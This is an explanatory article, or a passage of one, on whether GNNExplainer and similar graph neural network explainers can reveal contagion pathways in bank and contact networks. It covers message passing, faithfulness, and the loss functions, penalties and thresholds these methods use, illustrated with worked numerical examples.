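# GNNExplainer and minimal-subgraph explanations of graph neural networks: can they identify contagion pathways?

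## Graph neural networks, contagion, and two meanings of "pathway"

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a banking system, the nodes are banks and the edges are loans, and in an epidemic they are people and contacts. A GNN can predict whether a bank will get into distress or a person will fall ill, but its output doesn't include an explanation.

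Researchers have therefore built explainers, methods that take a trained GNN and one of its predictions and score parts of the graph by how much they account for that prediction. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) presented the first general explainer, which looks for a small subgraph that largely preserves the prediction. Some authors interpret that subgraph as the route by which distress or disease spread. Whether this interpretation is justified depends on how a GNN computes its predictions and on what a route of contagion is.

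### A bank network and a contact network

*CoMap* (Covi, Gorpe and Kok, 2019), a European Central Bank paper on contagion among euro area banks, illustrates its method with four banks. An arrow runs from one bank to another if trouble at the first can cost the second money, either because the second has lent to the first or because it depends on the first for funding. The arrows run from bank 1 to banks 2 and 4, from bank 2 to bank 4, and from bank 4 to banks 2 and 3. Each bank also has node features, such as its capital, liquid assets and profits, and each arrow can have its own feature, such as the size of the exposure. The real network in the paper has 199 banking groups and 1,264 exposures.

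*Methods Combining Genomic and Epidemiological Data in the Reconstruction of Transmission Trees* (Duault, Durand and Canini, 2022) describes a small outbreak that can be represented as a contact network. Person D infects person U, whom nobody tests or records. U infects A and C, and C infects B. The node features might be age, vaccination status and the date of first symptoms. A full contact network would include the four links along which the infection passed and many more between people who met without infecting each other. In practice, the recorded network would not include U.

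### Message passing and the computation graph

Almost every GNN in use works by message passing, as Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, explains. Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features. A layer of the network then changes every node's numbers in three steps, which Ying and colleagues write as follows for node $i$ at layer $l$:

1. Message. Each neighbour $j$ produces a message from the two nodes' current numbers $h$ and the relation $r_{ij}$ between them: $m_{ij}^l = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij})$.
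2. Aggregation. The node combines the messages from all its neighbours, usually by a sum, a mean or a maximum, so that the order of the neighbours makes no difference: $M_i^l = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^l\})$.
3. Update. The node's new numbers depend on the combined message and on its old numbers: $h_i^l = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^l, h_i^{l-1})$.

Training sets the parameters inside these functions, and all nodes share them.

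A very simple layer can show what happens on the four banks. Each bank has one feature, which is 1 for bank 1 (the bank in trouble) and 0 for the others. Each message is the sender's current number, aggregation adds up the messages, and the update adds half of that sum to the receiver's own number.

| Bank | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
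| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

After one layer, bank 3 is still at 0 because its only incoming arrow comes from bank 4, which started at 0. In the second layer, bank 4 passes on what it received from bank 1 in the first, and bank 3 rises to 0.25.

If we delete the arrow from bank 1 to bank 2 and run the two layers again, bank 3 still ends at 0.25. This is because bank 1's feature needs three steps to reach bank 3 by way of bank 2, and the model has only two. With a third layer, bank 3 would end at 0.875 with the arrow and 0.75 without it.

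The same holds for any message-passing network. A GNN with two layers can use information from a node's neighbours and their neighbours, but nothing further away. The nodes and edges that can affect the prediction for one node make up its computation graph. For bank 3 and two layers, that is the arrow from bank 4 to bank 3, the arrows from banks 1 and 2 to bank 4, and the banks at their ends. Ying and colleagues built their explainer on the fact that, once the model is trained, the computation graph and the features of its nodes fully determine the prediction, so an explanation need contain nothing else. An explainer that works inside the computation graph therefore cannot recover a chain of events that runs outside it.

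### What it means to find a pathway of contagion

In contagion, one node's state causes a connected node's state to change. For example, a bank fails because its borrower failed, or a person falls ill because a colleague was infectious. Finding the pathway means identifying which node affected which, through which link, and in what order.

In the four-bank example, bank 1 fails by assumption. Its failure brings down bank 2 and costs bank 4 some of its capital, though not enough to make it fail. Bank 2's failure then causes bank 4 a second loss, and the two losses together bring down bank 4, which in turn brings down bank 3. Bank 4's failure also causes a loss to bank 2, but this has no effect because bank 2 has already failed.

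A supervisor can act on a pathway like this. With enough extra capital, bank 2 would survive the failure of bank 1. Bank 4 could then bear its remaining loss, and bank 3 would not come under pressure. Covi and colleagues propose using such results to set capital and liquidity requirements for individual banks and limits on large exposures.

Epidemiologists call the equivalent object a transmission tree, which is a graph of infected people with an arrow from each person to those he or she infected. *Quantifying the value of viral genomics when inferring who infected whom*, a study of the 2014–16 Ebola outbreak in Guinea, gives reasons for reconstructing one, including identifying the populations at risk and judging whether an intervention has reduced transmission. Trees are hard to establish because interviews with patients are often unreliable or incomplete, and some infections go undetected.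 The number of possible trees also grows very fast with the number of people. Duault and colleagues cite a formula by which $n$ people can be joined into $n^{n-2}$ different trees, ignoring which case came first. That makes 125 trees for five people and 100 million for ten.

### Message paths and transmission paths

"Pathway" can also refer to a message path inside the model, which is a route through the GNN's layers by which one node's features reach the node whose outcome the model predicts. A transmission path, by contrast, is the sequence of contacts or exposures along which infection or distress spread in the real world. Ying and colleagues use the word for message paths. Their diagram of a computation graph, which does not depict contagion, marks the "important neural message-passing pathways" that bring useful information to the predicted node.

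The two meanings of "pathway" give different answers in the four-bank example. In the two-layer model above, bank 3's score of 0.25 comes entirely from bank 1 through bank 4. Removing either the arrow from 1 to 4 or the one from 4 to 3 reduces the score to zero, and removing any other arrow doesn't change it. A perfect explainer would therefore return those two arrows and leave out bank 2. But bank 4 would have survived if bank 2 had not failed. A supervisor who took the subgraph for the transmission path would overlook bank 2, where extra capital would have stopped the chain.

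A deeper model would take bank 2 into account, but its message paths would still not be transmission paths. The layers of a GNN usually run one after another on a single snapshot of the graph, so their order is not the order of events. Edges carry messages even if no contagion passed along them. If edges have no direction, as in a record of who met whom, messages run both ways, including from the person who caught the disease to the person who passed it on.

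### The claim and what it needs

Uddin (2026) writes in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* that GNNExplainer finds the minimal subgraph that best explains a prediction, "producing network-level explanations that reveal specific contagion pathways". Finding that subgraph reveals contagion pathways only if four conditions hold.

An explanation can identify a contagion pathway only if the model uses the edges, and a GNN may get nearly everything it needs from a bank's own accounts. Even heavy use of the edges does not prove that the connections matter. In *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023) found that GNNs tend to rely on the graph even where ignoring it would give better predictions. They also proved that when the true answer does not depend on the graph, training may fail to produce a model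 that ignores it, even with unlimited data.

The explainer has to report that use faithfully. It must return only edges the prediction depended on and not leave out others that mattered just as much.

The recorded edges have to be real channels. A loan can transmit a loss, but many financial graphs contain other kinds of edges. In *A Temporal Multiplex Graph Neural Network for Systemic Risk Transmission*, Umeorah and Fadina (2026) connect banks whose balance sheets are similar and banks whose liquidity moves together. They acknowledge that these edges are not contractual exposures, but describe their analysis of the effects of edge changes as a way to uncover transmission pathways. Similarity between two balance sheets does not in itself transmit losses. The graph can also omit real channels, such as every contact of the unrecorded person U.

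Finally, the model's reliance on an edge has to reflect cause rather than correlation. Suppose two banks lend to each other and to the same property developers. The developers go bankrupt, and their defaults cause both banks to fail. A GNN may well learn that distress at one bank predicts distress at the other, and an explainer may correctly report that the model used the loans between them, even though neither bank brought down the other.

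This situation is probably common. In *Economic shocks and contagion in the euro area banking sector*, Covi, Montagna and Torri (2019) simulated 50,000 economic shocks using data on euro area banks for the third quarter of 2018. Long-term lending between banks tripled the probability of a systemic event (more than 1.5% of banks in distress at once), to 0.196%. But the average bank's probability of default came mainly from losses on companies and households, and contagion between banks raised it only slightly. If that is right, a GNN trained to predict distress bank by bank will learn mostly from failures that no other bank caused.

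### Faithfulness and plausibility

People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, which is a poor test of whether it describes the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing models, distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In work on GNNs, such as *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), plausibility also covers agreement with a pattern that the designer of the data planted and expects an accurate model to have learned.

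An explanation that highlights a failed bank's loan to a bankrupt borrower is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model used only the bank's profits. If the model instead relied on a trivial loan to a healthy bank, an explanation that highlights that loan is faithful but implausible.

*GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes faithful explanations that looked wrong because the GNN itself was flawed. The method generates graphs that show which features a GNN uses to recognize a whole class. For some classes, these graphs did not match the shape that defined the class, which suggested that the GNN was relying on partly correct features. In a follow-up test that supported this interpretation, the GNN assigned a large share of deliberately misleading graphs to a class they did not belong to.

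Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. A bank supervisor who sees a neat chain of large, troubled banks is in much the same position.

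An explanation can be faithful or plausible and still be wrong about the world. If a model has learned a coincidence, a faithful explanation will reproduce it. A plausible explanation may only match what people already believed about how distress spreads.

Faithfulness also covers more than one property. One common test keeps only the explanation, which is sufficient if the prediction stays the same. Another removes the explanation, which is necessary if the prediction changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two kinds of test can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

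The conflict matters for minimal subgraphs in particular. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) counts an explanation as faithful only if it is both sufficient and necessary, and proves that on some tasks a minimal subgraph that distinguishes the classes has a faithfulness of zero. Suppose a bank has lent to two failing borrowers, and either loan alone is enough for the model to predict distress. The smallest sufficient subgraph contains only one of the loans. That loan isn't necessary, because if it were removed, the other loan, which the explanation omits, would still support the prediction.

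## How GNNExplainer chooses a subgraph

GNNExplainer gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until the GNN assigns a high probability to its original prediction while the total weight stays low. The edges with the highest weights form the explanation subgraph. Ying and colleagues derive this procedure from information theory, but the derivation contains several approximations that affect which edges the user sees.

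Consider a GNN that predicts whether a bank will get into distress. The bank has lent to two troubled banks (edges A and B) and receives funding from a sound one (edge C). The model's score is

$$z = 2A + 2B - C - 0.5$$

where each letter stands for the weight of that edge and the −0.5 comes from the bank's own accounts. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability of distress, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

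| Edges kept | Score $z$ | Probability of distress $p$ | $-\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.079 |
| A and B | 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.030 |
| A alone, or B alone | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| C with A, or C with B | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| None | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.974 |
| C alone | −1.5 | 0.182 | 1.701 |

Given all three edges, the model predicts distress with a probability of 0.924, which is the prediction to explain. The last column uses natural logarithms and is close to zero when the predicted probability of distress is near one. It grows as that probability falls.

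### From mutual information to conditional entropy

Ying and colleagues start from mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. They look for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that tells us most about the model's label $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S} \; MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two classes, it is zero when the model gives one of them a probability of 1, and highest when each has a probability of 0.5. The first term, $H(Y)$, does not depend on the subgraph, because the model is already trained and no longer changes. Maximizing the mutual information is therefore the same as minimizing the second term, the conditional entropy:

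$$H(Y \mid G_S, X_S) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\Phi(Y \mid G_S, X_S)\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the trained GNN and $P_\Phi$ is the probability it gives to each label. The best subgraph is the one that makes the model's prediction most certain. Ying and colleagues keep it small by capping its size at $K_M$.

*GNNExplainer: Generating Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* states that the subgraph with the lowest conditional entropy in effect maximizes the probability of the original prediction. That does not always follow, because entropy is also low when a subgraph makes the model confident in the opposite prediction. In the example, edge A alone gives a probability of distress of 0.818. Edge C alone gives 0.182, or a 0.818 probability that the bank is safe. Both have an entropy of 0.475, so conditional entropy cannot distinguish a subgraph that supports the prediction from one that contradicts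 it. The loss that GNNExplainer minimizes in practice does not have this problem.

### From whole subgraphs to edge weights

A graph with three edges has only eight possible subgraphs, so it is possible to try them all. In general, $M$ edges allow $2^M$ subgraphs, as *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) points out, which introduces PGExplainer, a successor that uses the same objective. A computation graph with 100 edges has more than $10^{30}$ subgraphs, too many to try.

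Ying and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form a soft adjacency matrix $A_S$. An ordinary adjacency matrix has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The soft version can have a value such as 0.7 in place of a 1, but it must keep every 0, so the explanation cannot include an edge that is not in the original graph.

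To justify the soft matrix, they treat the subgraph as random. Instead of one subgraph, the method now looks for a probability distribution $\mathcal{G}$ over subgraphs with the lowest average entropy:

$$\min_{\mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{G_S \sim \mathcal{G}} \, H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

Computing this average would still require running the GNN on a great many subgraphs. They replace it with a single run on the average graph, in which each edge's weight is its probability of being present:

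$$\min_{\mathcal{G}} \; H(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}}[G_S], X = X_S)$$

Ying and colleagues justify the new objective with Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to the function of an average. If a function $f$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never runs below the curve, then $f(\mathbb{E}[X]) \le \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. They say that the new objective is an upper bound on the old one, but under the convexity they assume, it is a lower bound. Minimizing it can therefore leave the original objective high, whereas minimizing an upper bound would also limit the original.

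The gap can be large even in a simple case. Suppose edges A and B are each present with a probability of one half, independently, and C is absent. The four possible graphs contain neither edge, only A, only B, or both. Their average $-\log p$ is 0.352. The average graph has both edges at half strength, which gives a score of 1.5 and a $-\log p$ of 0.201, so it looks better than the real subgraphs do on average.

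In that example, $-\log p$ is convex in the edge weights because the score adds them up. GNNs with several layers multiply weights along a path. In the two-layer model of four banks, bank 3's score is 0.25 times the product of the weights on the arrows from bank 1 to bank 4 and from bank 4 to bank 3. Such a product is neither convex nor concave, so Jensen's inequality gives no bound in either direction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that convexity does not hold for neural networks, but report that in practice the minimization, with added penalties, often led to good explanations.

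GNNExplainer also needs a distribution over subgraphs that a computer can handle. It uses a mean-field approximation, which treats the edges as independent, so the probability of a subgraph is a product of separate edge probabilities. PGExplainer makes the same assumption. A reviewer of the paper by Ying and colleagues objected that some explanations depend on edges jointly, such as "either the route from a to c through b, or the one through d". A distribution with independent edges cannot represent this, because giving loans A and B a probability of one half each also allows both loans together and neither of them. The reviewer added that the paper did not assess how well the approximation matched the original objective.

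GNNExplainer gives each edge a separate weight, which is a limitation for studying contagion because the links in a chain of losses act together. If a loss passes from bank 1 to bank 4 and then to bank 3, each link matters only because the other is there. The GNN combines the two weights when it computes its score, but GNNExplainer's final list of weights doesn't show which edges worked together.

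### The loss and the penalties

Using one weight per edge removes the need for random sampling. Ying and colleagues give each edge an unrestricted real number, collect these numbers in a mask $M$, and apply the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to map them to values between 0 and 1. They multiply the result entry by entry with the computation graph's adjacency matrix $A_c$, then run the GNN on this weighted graph. An edge with a weight of 0.3 passes on 30% of its message.

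They also replace the entropy with a cross-entropy loss, which for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability of a chosen label $\hat{y}$:

$$\min_M \; -\log P_\Phi(Y = \hat{y} \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M), X = X_c)$$

This loss separates the subgraphs that entropy could not. It is 0.201 for edge A alone and 1.701 for edge C alone.

The chosen label is normally the one the model predicted, but a user can enter another label to find out what would make the model predict it. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, a tutorial for the widely used PyTorch Geometric library, lets the user choose between explaining the "model" and explaining the "phenomenon" behind the data. In GNNExplainer, this choice changes only the target label. The same trained GNN still computes the probabilities, using any coincidence it has learned, so even a "phenomenon" explanation may not show what happened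 in the world.

On its own, the loss gives no reason to drop an edge that helps even slightly. The method therefore adds penalties. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write the version that most software uses as

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \alpha \sum_{e} \omega_e + \beta H(\Omega)$$

where $\omega_e$ is the weight of edge $e$ and $\Omega$ is the whole set of weights. The size penalty $\alpha$ charges for every unit of weight. The entropy penalty $\beta$ is unrelated to the entropy of the prediction. It charges for weights in the middle, with the highest charge at 0.5 and none at 0 or 1, and so pushes the mask towards a clear decision on each edge.

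The strength of these penalties varies between implementations. The PyTorch Geometric 2.7.0 documentation for *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.GNNExplainer* lists the number of steps and the learning rate, but the penalties appear only in the source code. DGL has the same defaults, while DIG, a library for research on graph learning, has much lower ones for edges.

| Setting | Ying and colleagues | PyTorch Geometric and DGL | DIG |
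|---|---|---|---|
| Edge size | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Edge entropy | Used, value not stated | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Feature size | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Feature entropy | Used, value not stated | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steps | 100–300 | 100 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ying and colleagues also used a penalty of 0.5 based on the graph's Laplacian matrix. Penalties of this type usually discourage edges between nodes with dissimilar values. PyTorch Geometric omits this penalty, so two analysts who both report using GNNExplainer may have minimized different functions.

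PyTorch Geometric sums the edge weights for the size penalty but averages the entropy over the edges. The entropy penalty on each edge therefore has a strength of 1/3 in a graph with three edges and 0.01 in a graph with 100, while the size penalty stays at 0.005 per edge. The PyTorch Geometric documentation recommends adjusting the size penalty to the average number of connections per node, especially for graphs denser than those in the original paper. This advice applies to networks of large banks, which can be dense.

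### The feature mask

A prediction may depend on a bank's capital as much as on its loans, so GNNExplainer can learn a feature mask $F$ alongside the edge mask. The feature mask has one entry per feature, such as capital or liquid assets, and the same mask applies to every node in the subgraph.

The simplest way to hide a feature is to set it to zero, but zero can be informative. If a bank has no liquid assets, its entry is already zero, and hiding it changes nothing, even if the lack of liquid assets is the reason for the prediction. Ying and colleagues deal with this by replacing hidden features with values drawn from the data:

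$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

Where the mask is 1, the node keeps its real feature value, and where it is 0, the node gets the randomly drawn value in $Z$. The user sets $K_F$, the maximum number of features in the explanation. The GNNExplainer paper sets it to five in all its experiments.

PyTorch Geometric and DGL do not include this replacement. They multiply the features by the mask, which brings back the problem with zeros. An analyst who uses either library to decide whether a prediction came from a bank's accounts or its connections should check which features are often zero.

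### The algorithm

In full, the procedure for one node is as follows.

1. Run the trained GNN on the original graph and record the label it predicts.
2. Take the node's computation graph.
3. Give each edge and each feature a random starting number for its mask.
4. Turn these numbers into weights between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function.
5. Run the GNN, without changing its own parameters, with each message multiplied by its edge weight and each feature masked.
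6. Add the penalties to the negative log probability of the recorded label.
7. Change the masks slightly in the direction that reduces this total, and return to step 4. Repeat for a set number of steps.
8. Remove the edges whose weights fall below a threshold.
9. Keep the part that is still connected to the node.

Ying and colleagues set the threshold to the highest value that leaves a connected subgraph of at least size $K_M$. If several edges tie, they keep them all. In PyTorch Geometric, the user can instead keep a fixed number of top edges or choose the threshold directly.

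The last step can shorten a chain. Suppose the edge from bank 1 to bank 4 has a weight of 0.8 and the edge from bank 4 to bank 3 has a weight of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 removes the second edge. The first edge then has no connection to bank 3, the node being explained, so GNNExplainer removes it too. The explanation omits bank 1, where the distress began, even though its edge had the higher weight.

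The same optimization works for other kinds of prediction. When a GNN predicts a link between two nodes, GNNExplainer learns a mask for each endpoint. When the GNN classifies a whole graph, the mask covers all the edges, and the explanation may consist of disconnected pieces. Users who expect a connected explanation can keep only the largest piece.

Ying and colleagues also describe a way to summarize explanations for a whole class. They choose a reference node whose internal representation is close to the class average, align other nodes' explanations with its explanation, and take the median of the aligned graphs. The resulting prototype shows a structure that the explanations share. For distressed banks, it might be a lender with several failing borrowers. Because the alignment matches banks by position and features, the prototype shows a typical pattern, not a route between particular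 banks.

### Which loans the example returns

In the example of the bank with three links, the total for every subgraph is easy to compute if each edge is either included or excluded and only the size penalty applies.

| Edges kept | Total with a penalty of 0.1 per edge | Total with a penalty of 0.3 per edge |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.379 | 0.979 |
| A and B | **0.230** | 0.630 |
| A alone, or B alone | 0.301 | **0.501** |
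| C with A, or C with B | 0.674 | 1.074 |
| None | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| C alone | 1.801 | 2.001 |

At a penalty of 0.1, the best explanation contains both loans. At 0.3, it contains only one, and A and B tie exactly. The change from two loans to one happens at about 0.17, and above about 0.77 the best explanation is empty. The model and its prediction stay the same throughout, so the number of routes in the explanation depends on the penalty that the user or the software has chosen.

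Edge C is absent from every winning subgraph, and would be even with no penalty, because removing it raises the probability of distress. He et al. prove that if an edge's effect on the score is negative at every weight between 0 and 1, the weight that best fits the prediction is 0. This result links the method to the model's gradients, and they use it to explain an earlier finding that GNNExplainer doesn't distinguish evidence against a prediction from irrelevant evidence. A supervisor reading the explanation would not learn that funding from the sound bank was lowering the distress score. He et al. also propose one remedy, which is to run the explainer again with the opposite label. In the example, with a penalty of 0.1, that run selects only C.

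Soft weights make the tie between the two loans much wider. With a penalty of 0.3, the total is lowest when C is 0 and the probability of distress is 0.85. This requires $A + B$ to be about 1.12, and any split will do. Three of the equally good answers are:

- A at 1 and B at 0.12;
- both at 0.56;
- A at 0.12 and B at 1.

A threshold of 0.5 turns these into A alone, both loans, and B alone. The entropy penalty favours the uneven splits, but that still leaves two mirror-image answers, and which one the explainer returns depends on the random starting weights. If the distress came through B, an explanation that shows only A correctly identifies one way to support the prediction but misidentifies the contagion pathway. It takes several runs with different starting weights to reveal this kind of tie.

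### What "minimal" means

GNNExplainer doesn't guarantee that the subgraph it chooses is the smallest that would do. Ying and colleagues call their explanations small and compact. Uddin, in connecting GNNExplainer to contagion pathways, uses the stronger word "minimal", which can suggest such a guarantee.

In the example, one loan is enough for the model to predict distress, since 0.818 is well above one half. With a size penalty of 0.1, the best explanation still has two loans because the second makes the model more confident. The usual default is much lower, at 0.005, so an edge is worth keeping if it raises the probability of the predicted label by about half a percent of its value, for example from 0.900 to 0.905. The size penalty alone will therefore leave many edges that matter little, and most of the reduction in size comes from the threshold.

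The threshold in turn depends on the size limit, $K_M$. In the formal objective, $K_M$ is a maximum. In the experiments, however, Ying and colleagues chose a threshold that left a subgraph of at least that size, so the procedure would not return a smaller one even if it were enough. On real data, they set $K_M$ to 10. On artificial data, they set it to the size of the pattern they had planted, but nobody studying an actual banking crisis knows the size of the right answer in advance.

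A rule that keeps a fixed number of edges can also return edges that barely affect the prediction. If a GNN relies almost entirely on a bank's own accounts, the rule still returns the ten highest-ranked edges, and a chart of them looks like any other explanation. Another reviewer of the paper by Ying and colleagues asked how users could tell whether an explanation came from the model or from restrictions like these. The reviewer suspected that a small limit would produce simple explanations made up mostly of immediate neighbours. In a contagion study, this would make distress seem to come from direct counterparties even if the model had used information from further away.

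The search may also stop early. Adam, the usual optimization method, tends to change each mask parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter can move by about 1 in total. After the sigmoid, that takes an edge weight from 0.5 to about 0.73 at most, or down to about 0.27. An example in the DGL documentation, for a node with 12 edges in its computation graph, ends with weights between 0.09 and 0.90. These weights rank the edges but don't separate those needed for the prediction from the rest.

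A longer run can settle on the wrong answer. In the three-edge example with PyTorch Geometric's penalties on edges, once A and B have reached 1, C's weight falls towards 0, as it should, only if it is below about 0.54. Above that, the entropy penalty outweighs the loss and pushes the weight towards 1. The search then ends with all three edges and a total of 0.094, although A and B without C would give 0.040. It stays there because any small change to the weights raises the total.

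The basic algorithm also does not test the final subgraph. The loss applies to the weighted graph, before the threshold removes any edges. If both loans end with a weight of 0.56, the weighted graph gives a probability of distress of 0.85. A threshold of 0.6 then removes both, and the model's probability falls to 0.378, which reverses the prediction. Running the GNN once more on the remaining edges takes little compute and shows whether they are a sufficient explanation.

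### Edges kept and edges removed

Ying and colleagues explain their objective partly by the effect of removing a node. They write that a node is a good counterfactual explanation if removing it from the computation graph greatly reduces the probability of the prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* gives a similar reason for including an edge. But the objective both methods share measures how well the model predicts with the edges that are kept. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) therefore describes it as capturing sufficiency, and contrasts it with CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for a change that flips the prediction.

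With a penalty of 0.3, GNNExplainer can return A alone as its explanation. Removing A from the full graph lowers the probability of distress from 0.924 to 0.622, so the model still predicts distress because B remains. Only removing both loans reverses the prediction, lowering the probability to 0.182. A supervisor deciding which exposure to limit needs to know the effect of removing it, but GNNExplainer's loss never includes the model's prediction on the full graph with the explanation removed.

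## Other rules for choosing the subgraph: sufficient, necessary and searched-for explanations

Later explainers choose the subgraph differently from GNNExplainer. Some look for the fewest edges whose removal reverses the prediction. Others score a connected subgraph as a whole, or train a single network to explain many predictions. When several routes support the same prediction, these methods can return different subgraphs for the same model.

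### Sufficient and necessary subgraphs

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, define sufficiency and necessity as conditions on the model's output. Let the mask $M$ be 1 for every edge in the explanation and 0 for every other edge, and let $\hat{y}$ be the label that the GNN predicts from the whole computation graph $A_c$. Then

$$\text{sufficient:} \quad \arg\max_y P_\Phi(y \mid A_c \odot M) = \hat{y}$$

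$$\text{necessary:} \quad \arg\max_y P_\Phi(y \mid A_c - A_c \odot M) \neq \hat{y}$$

The full versions mask node features in the same way. For the bank with three links, whose score was $2A + 2B - C - 0.5$, the conditions give the following results.

| Explanation | Probability of distress with only these edges | Probability without them | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 0.818 | 0.622 | Yes | No |
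| A and B | 0.971 | 0.182 | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and C | 0.924 | 0.378 | Yes | Yes |
| C alone | 0.182 | 0.971 | No | No |

Loan A or loan B alone is enough for the model to predict distress, so either one is a correct answer for a supervisor who wants the smallest sufficient explanation. The smallest necessary explanation includes both loans, because reversing the prediction requires cutting both.

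In a chain, the smallest necessary explanation is smaller than the smallest sufficient one. Suppose the two-layer model of four banks labels a bank as distressed if its score is above 0.1. Preserving bank 3's label takes both arrows in the chain from bank 1 through bank 4 to bank 3, but removing either arrow reverses the label. The smallest necessary explanation is therefore a single arrow, which doesn't show where the distress came from.

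| Routes to the predicted bank | Smallest sufficient explanation | Smallest necessary explanation | Smallest explanation that is both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two loans, either of them enough | One loan | Both loans | Both loans |
| One chain of two links | Both links | One link | Both links |
| Two separate chains of two links, either of them enough | One whole chain | One link from each chain | One whole chain and one link from the other |

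The last row shows that even an explanation that is both sufficient and necessary can leave out part of a route. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves a general version of this result using prime implicants. A prime implicant is a subgraph that guarantees the prediction no matter which of the graph's other edges are present, and that stops doing so if any part of it is removed. An explanation is fully sufficient only if it contains a whole prime implicant. To be necessary to any degree, it must overlap with every prime implicant, but it need not contain them all. An analyst would need the complete set to see every route, and finding that set generally takes too much computation.

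The guarantee is stricter than the simple condition for sufficiency. Suppose that funding from the sound bank lowered the distress score by 3 instead of 1. The model would still predict distress from the full graph, with a probability of 0.622, and loan A alone would still give 0.818. But A together with the funding would give only 0.182. A alone reproduces the prediction only because the explanation leaves out the funding, so the prime implicant contains both loans.

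Redundant evidence may be common. *Zorro* (2021) describes an explainer that selects nodes and features, and a variant that keeps searching for explanations that do not overlap with earlier ones. About half of the 300 nodes studied had between two and ten such explanations, each leading the GNN to the same decision. Two of these explanations can involve the same node with different features, so the result does not show how many separate routes there were, but it suggests that a single minimal subgraph often leaves out alternatives.

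Several explainers look for subgraphs that are both sufficient and necessary. Tan and colleagues' method, CF², looks for the smallest set of edges and features for which the predicted label's probability is high when the GNN is given only that set and low when it is given only the rest. They illustrate why both properties matter with a molecule labeled mutagenic because of its nitrobenzene structure. Aiming only for sufficiency adds edges from other carbon rings, while aiming only for necessity returns just three edges. Removing those edges breaks the nitrobenzene structure, but they are too few to show it.

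*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* proposes an explainer that maximizes a lower bound on the probability that an explanation is both necessary and sufficient. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) instead treats reproducing the prediction and changing it as competing goals, and searches for subgraphs that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other.

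### Finding the smallest cut

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that changes the prediction. For GNNs, the best-known method of finding one is CF-GNNExplainer. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{dist}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{dist}$ is the number of deleted edges. The term $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ pushes down the probability of the original label and becomes zero once the label has changed. The procedure for one node is as follows.

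1. Start with every edge of the computation graph in place and give each one an adjustable number.
2. Apply the sigmoid function to these numbers and delete any edge that falls below 0.5.
3. Run the GNN on the remaining graph. If the label has changed, save the result unless an earlier one needed fewer deletions.
4. Adjust the numbers to reduce the loss and return to step 2. Lucic and colleagues repeated this 500 times.

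This avoids two weaknesses of GNNExplainer. The user doesn't have to choose the size of the explanation, and the GNN has already predicted a different label for any result the method returns.

On three artificial datasets, CF-GNNExplainer deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average, but it found no way to change the prediction for 21%, 7% and 39% of the nodes. A random search succeeded for every node, although it deleted about 503 edges on average on the densest dataset. CF-GNNExplainer therefore missed changes that were possible, so a supervisor who gets no result cannot conclude that a bank's connections made no difference.

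In other cases, deleting any set of edges would leave the prediction unchanged. If the bank's own accounts added 1.5 to the distress score instead of subtracting 0.5, the model would still predict distress, with a probability of 0.622, after both loans were removed.

### Adding edges and changing features

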